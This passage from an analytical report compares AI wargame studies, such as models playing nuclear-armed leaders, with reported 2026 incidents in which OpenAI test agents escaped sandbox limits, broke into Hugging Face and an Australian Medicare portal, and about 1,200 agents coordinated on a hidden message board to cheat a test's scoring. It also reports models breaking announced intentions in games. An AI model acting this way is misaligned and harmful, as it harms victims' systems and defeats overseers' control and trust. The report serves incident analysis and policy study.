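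Some changes to the instructions had odd effects. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation with China. Longer simulated discussions also led to more aggressive choices, so a researcher could change the outcome just by asking for a longer transcript.

The discussions were poor. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate. Describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to its choices. The lack of disagreement is a serious problem for studying delay, because a simulated Cabinet that agrees at once would not reproduce the long debates in the European exercises.

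Hogan and Brennen did find that the leaders' characters affected the outcome in Snow Globe. Two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, wanted the same province, and the researchers ran each combination of leaders 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two "doves", four runs with one dove and one "hawk", and 14 runs with two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but conflict was clearly more common with two hawks.

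The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem because the studies instructed their players differently. Lamparth and colleagues described what sort of people the players were. Hogan and Brennen told each hawk to pursue a national aim even if this meant starting a war, which is more like an order than a description of personality.

### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

The most widely reported results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. In each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move, then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

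The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

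The 95 per cent figure may include games in which neither side deliberately used a nuclear weapon. Each option has a hidden score, and Payne counts a game as having tactical nuclear use if an action scores 450 or more. Two of the options above that threshold are threats of a strategic strike rather than actual strikes, and an accident could also raise a lesser threat above it.

The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats of a strategic strike earned much less territory until someone had crossed the tactical nuclear threshold. The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, a leader who backed down would lose their allies. A player that made concessions under these rules would probably have lost, so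 it is not very surprising that no player made any.

But the rules do not fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold only 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one.

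Payne suspects that OpenAI's training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. He can't confirm this without access to the training. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, human players in Intelligence Rising took a similar gamble when they deployed unsafe AI in the last round.

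Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a government with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons.

They are more useful as evidence about deception. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announced intentions a little under three-quarters of the time, and Gemini's only half the time. Claude was usually reliable in minor moves, but its nuclear actions often went further than it had announced. Model players can therefore make and break promises, which any test of an AI treaty requires.

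How often they did so might depend heavily on who made the model. Payne also describes an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. A simulated treaty might therefore be more likely to hold between two OpenAI models than between two Gemini models.

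### When nobody tells the players what to want

A smaller experiment described in War on the Rocks had a very different result. Language models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries in a military crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own goals and could make any move. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The organisers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations.

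In the third version, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game then turned nuclear. They suggest that a game's objectives may do more to cause escalation than any tendency in the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training material, which they think contains far more about deterrence and coercion than about calming a crisis.

The first two versions differed from Payne's games in at least two ways, since the players had no set goals and no menu. Payne does not spell out an ultimate goal either, but his scenarios make clear what counts as defeat. Sorting the games by these two features shows which combination is missing:

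| | Free-form moves | Menu of moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Players set their own goals** | Red and Blue avoid war in two versions | Neither experiment tried this |
| **The game supplies a goal or defines defeat** | Nuclear weapons used once Red has an objective | Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games |

The third version kept the free-form moves and still turned nuclear, so a menu is apparently not necessary for escalation, though it could still encourage it. Of Payne's 30 options, 21 are escalatory, so a player choosing at random would escalate 70 per cent of the time. Running Payne's game without stakes, deadlines or rewards for escalation would test the missing combination, a menu without those pressures. If the models stayed peaceful, the menu would look fairly harmless.

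A game that limits players to a list of moves can be as realistic as one that allows free-form moves. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) argues that real strategic simulations give players predefined roles, a limited range of actions and a fixed cycle of decisions. A president may also choose from a list of options that advisers have prepared.

The organisers ran each version of the Red and Blue games only a few times, so chance alone could account for the difference, and they say themselves that the results can't settle the cause. More runs would reduce the effect of chance, but they would not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. The organisers therefore recommend comparing models from different companies and checking them against outside evidence.

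### A race between simulated laboratories

One small open-source simulation comes closer to the rivalry in Intelligence Rising. Four models each play the company that made them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, and a company can take up to two actions per turn, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor. The companies can also send each other short messages. Panels of three models check the proposed moves and score the results.

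The developers ran the simulation dozens of times and found that more communication between the AIs was correlated with more cooperation. This is weak evidence that a back channel between rivals helps, because the players decided how much to use it, and companies already inclined to cooperate may have sent more messages. A better test would switch the channel on in a randomly chosen half of the games.

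The games also lasted only three turns, and the players always told the truth about their actions. The games therefore can't show whether communication would prevent the secret cheating that broke treaties late in Intelligence Rising. Communication might even help cheats, because reassuring messages can make a company's secret project easier to hide. The developers want to try longer games with deception and hidden information, and to add international agreements to the list of actions.

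The scoring had a large effect too. The companies gathered more computing power when the score depended more on resources, and they were more honest and showed more restraint in the race when it depended more on a panel's judgement of their conduct. An unexpected breakthrough in AI alignment also made them more open, while a scenario in which governments took greater control of AI made them hoard resources. The developers regard these patterns as preliminary.

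### People and models in the same game

Models can also help human players instead of replacing them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this that the CIA and IQT ran with Snow Globe in April 2025. Six people worked together on a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with help from AI assistants that ran on GPT-4o. They could choose from six characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician who focused on immediate problems and a Strategist who took a longer view.

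The assistants behaved differently from one another, sometimes without prompting. For example, when a player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it considered the long term but steered the player towards Ukraine's immediate role. In an earlier, less successful trial, the assistants that the team had tailored to individual players all behaved much alike, and a smaller model often leaned towards negotiation even when this did not suit its character.

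Players gave the April game an average of 4.25 out of 5, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six players is not a whole number, so some apparently did not answer the survey. Four respondents would fit all the published figures. The survey measured whether players liked the assistants and found them useful, not whether the advice was good. Only one player, who had the most experience writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources.

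Players in a rogue-AI exercise might have to decide whether to trust their own AI advisers. Organisers could give half the groups an AI assistant that favours working with China and the other half one that favours confrontation, then compare the groups' recommendations. Humans would still make the final decision, so the experiment would measure how people respond to AI advice.

### What models could test about a rogue AI

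A limited search for research from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which models play states or laboratories facing a rogue AI. In the closest example, which is older, Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe to automate HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about problems involving an organisation's use of AI. A single model stood in for the group of human participants and responded to a random incident and a series of complications. The automated run took less than a minute, while a small human group may need 20 minutes or more. Nobody played a rival government, so the exercise could not test whether a coalition would form.

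Models would be most useful for finding out which parts of a scenario most affect its results. RAND could run Robot Insurgency a few hundred times with model players and have the agents spread worldwide in a week in some games and in a month in others. It could also vary who owned the agents, whether a Chinese team took part, and whether the briefing mentioned Taiwan. If a single sentence about Taiwan changed the model players' advice, RAND would have a good reason to test that sentence with people. The same method could show whether players in a treaty game cheat only when the rules reward cheating.

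Such tests can't show how human leaders would behave. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that, in economic simulations, models are less averse to losses than people are and put more value on immediate rewards. Both differences could distort a model's decision about whether to wait for better evidence of who launched an attack.

Studying model players can be useful even if they don't closely resemble people. The organisers of the Red and Blue games expect humans and AI to make strategic decisions together more often. If a president consults a language model about a rogue AI, it will matter whether the model tends to recommend a joint response with Beijing or an attack, and whether a deadline in the prompt changes its answer. Researchers can measure both directly, though they would have to repeat the tests whenever the government adopted a new model.

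## Do the real incidents of 2026 bear the exercises out?

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. In September the Australian government revealed that another OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal in June. The incidents strongly support one finding from the exercises, that people responding to a dangerous AI depend on its developer for information. They also show a delay before responders are briefed, which most exercises leave out because they begin with players already in a briefing. They provide almost no evidence on whether rival powers would act together, since no government needed a rival's help to stop the agents.

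### Hugging Face: nine days to find the culprit

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and had tried to seal the environment off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
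| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar behaviour in an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
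| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a separate alert led OpenAI to examine its tests, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation, but OpenAI had the logs that could explain it.

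Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the attack and four from Hugging Face's disclosure, close to the week that passes in RAND's Robot Insurgency before players learn that AI agents are responsible. Players are simply told the answer, but in the real attack it came from the company running the agents, after it had looked into an alert about something else. If the agents had been running on rented servers with no developer watching them, investigators would have had only the victim's evidence.

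The earlier warnings are more troubling than those nine days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response. On 27 June its staff found agents using an improvised message board but let the run continue. In early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

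This resembles the European officials' trouble deciding when an emergency begins, except that the on-call staff decided promptly, with incomplete information, rather than getting stuck in debate. A rule that any unauthorised internet access stops all similar work would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the attack.

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it quickly removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, in the first hours of 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models mainly responsible, but it then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI had needed nine days to find every version, even with full control over its own machines. This gives some support to the Robot Insurgency players, who doubted that a government could identify and switch off dangerous machines across a whole country.

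### What outside investigators could examine

Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore covers the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the decision to let the run continue. For those events, and so for most of the delay, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report.

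METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. Governments would want the basic facts within days. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and that it suggests narrower ones to establish those facts sooner.

The investigation also gives reason to revise one of RAND's scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, the agents don't communicate with each other, and no one knows what they want. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the unsanctioned message board. They worked together for days on ways to cheat on the test and get the scoring system to accept the result. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026)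 that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents coordinated far more than those in RAND's exercise, and their aim was much pettier and easier to discover. Investigators could work it out because they had OpenAI's records of what the agents did and wrote. Officials who want to know what motivates such agents, as the Robot Insurgency players did, might first find out who holds such records.

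### Medicare: 98 days from access to disclosure

The agent in the Australian case was researching public spending on medicine. When it could not get some of the data, it found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. This happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament on 23 November, show who knew what. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from them. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the date by which its security team had documented the breach. Together they give these intervals:

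| Step | Days | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal; OpenAI notices | 54 | OpenAI or Services Australia, by better monitoring |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 30 | OpenAI |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials hear of it | 9 | Services Australia |
| The prime minister tells the public | 5 | The Australian government |
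| **Total** | **98** | |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 93 days into the 98-day delay. An exercise that opens with a briefing for ministers would start at that point and miss almost all of the delay. RAND's "Day After" format does this by design because it studies decisions rather than detection. But an organiser who wants to find out why governments act late should probably start earlier, in the company and at the agency's front desk.

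OpenAI sent its message to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They began to verify it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying reports in the Guardian, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. It also reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Anyone at OpenAI who had rehearsed an incident with the Australian government would have known to telephone someone there.

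At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

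Groups in the exercises also hesitated because they wanted better evidence. In this case, waiting helped only OpenAI, which already had the evidence. Services Australia could not protect itself while OpenAI was completing its account. If the agent had been spreading and the number of infected machines had doubled every three days (the invented rate used earlier for illustration), that number would have grown a thousandfold in those 30 days.

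OpenAI had told Hugging Face much sooner, on the day it made the connection. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the attacker, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. A company feels much less pressure to report quickly to a victim who isn't asking, so experience alone may not prevent such delays. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of past tests prompted by the very public Hugging Face incident, and it still took a month to report the breach.

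Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the hearing that it would welcome one. A strict duty could remove most of the 30 days, but it would not shorten the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Noticing takes a lot of work. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for similar cases. It had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

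The European exercises suggested that ministers would hesitate to act against a company their own government had backed. Australia is only a weak test of this, because OpenAI was a foreign company whose mistake had harmed Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the government criticised OpenAI in public and set up a task force, even though it was keen to attract investment from American AI companies. The government had no policy of its own to disown, although the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had to promise an inquiry into why government systems had missed the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

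### Pauses without an agreement to break

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. In August it suspended some other training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose agents had also broken into other organisations' systems, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

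OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

That decision contrasts with Intelligence Rising, where no team ever delayed its final deployment over safety. But OpenAI gave up much less than those teams would have, since it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and could release the new model later. The contrast supports the suspicion that the teams were reckless partly because they knew which round was the last. It doesn't show that a company would hold back a model it expected to decide the race.

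Other companies carried on. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, though ETV Bharat reported that he also pointed to Meta's delay of one model over safety and security. Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's latest pause. This is poor evidence that Google exploited the pause, because such a model takes months to prepare. It would be stronger evidence of exploitation if a rival enlarged a training run after hearing that OpenAI had stopped.

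None of this was defection in the games' sense. Each company decided on its own to pause and did not make its pause conditional on anyone else's, so a rival that kept training did not break a promise.

The companies did start making promises to each other, or at least in parallel. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI and committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Realtid's *AI tog hackade myndighet* reports that leading AI companies, including OpenAI, appealed to the UN Security Council the same month for help regulating the technology.

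Intelligence Rising players rarely used a move to audit the leading companies, so the two companies' pledges on inspection go further than most of those teams did. But although both companies called for slower progress, neither promised to slow down.

The value of the inspections will depend on their terms. The Hugging Face investigators worked inside OpenAI and could read a great deal, but they could not investigate events before 7 July. An embedded evaluator with the same restriction would have had no say over the alert of 27 June. The pledge will be tested when an evaluator wants to examine or publish something that the company would rather leave alone.

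### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They would also hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

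The Robot Insurgency players wanted a private line to Beijing before any crisis, and the two governments quickly agreed on the same idea. However, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent singled out a different result, an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump,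 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) puts the leaders' next meeting in mid-December. None of these announcements gave a date for the channel's opening.

The Shenzhen agreement extends the promise the two countries made about nuclear weapons in 2024, and each government can keep it without the other's help. An incident channel requires more of them, because it works only if a government is willing to tell its rival about an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies.

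Experts disagree about what should count as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, only Triolo's trigger would have required a message to Beijing.

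Even if the two governments had adopted the lower threshold, Washington could not have sent a warning until OpenAI told it what had happened. Triolo likewise says that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. With delays like those in the Australian case, American officials would have called Beijing 12 weeks after the break-in. By then Chinese investigators might have found an American company's agent in a government system and drawn their own conclusions. Realtid notes that China's security minister already names leading American models as a direct risk.

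The channel is also not a coalition. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Players in Robot Insurgency thought it would be hard to confront China and cooperate with it at the same time. Both governments are now doing some of each, though neither currently needs anything urgent from the other.

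### How far the comparison reaches

The incidents bear on some assumptions in the exercises much more than on others:

| Assumption or finding in the exercises | Events of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responders depend on the developer for information (European exercises) | OpenAI had the decisive records in both incidents | Supported |
| The culprit becomes known in about a week (Robot Insurgency) | Nine days for Hugging Face, but Services Australia learned only from OpenAI | Supported in one case |
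| The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their aims (Robot Insurgency) | They coordinated, and records revealed what they were after | Contradicted |
| Developers don't delay deployment for safety (Intelligence Rising) | OpenAI reportedly shelved a model | Contradicted, at lower stakes |
| Americans seek China's help once they know an AI is responsible (Robot Insurgency) | Nobody needed China's help | Untested |
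| Someone cheats on a deal to slow down (Intelligence Rising) | Companies paused separately, without a deal | Untested |
| A misaligned AI gains power by advising leaders (AI Futures Project) | Agents tried to fool a test's scoring system | Untested |

OpenAI owned the agents in both incidents, admitted it and could switch them off, which explains all the untested rows. Nobody had to ask a foreign government to disconnect a data centre. No state was under suspicion for long, so officials never had to choose between preparing for a conflict with China and asking for its help, a choice that divided the Robot Insurgency groups.

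The harm was also small. At Hugging Face, the agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI found no evidence that the Australian agent had seen patient records. On the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, both incidents are closest to "deviation", a degree milder than the emergencies in most exercises.

Public knowledge of such incidents is uneven too. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but the Medicare breach is known because a developer searched its records and reported what it found. If another company has not searched, or has not reported what it found, its cases are missing from the comparison, and their delays are presumably longer. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, so some organisations may hear about an intrusion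 almost a year after it happened.

A more destructive agent would at least attract attention sooner, as the Hugging Face attack did. But OpenAI delayed telling Australia about a minor intrusion because it wanted to be sure of the facts, and a company that might be responsible for deaths would have a much stronger reason to make sure first.
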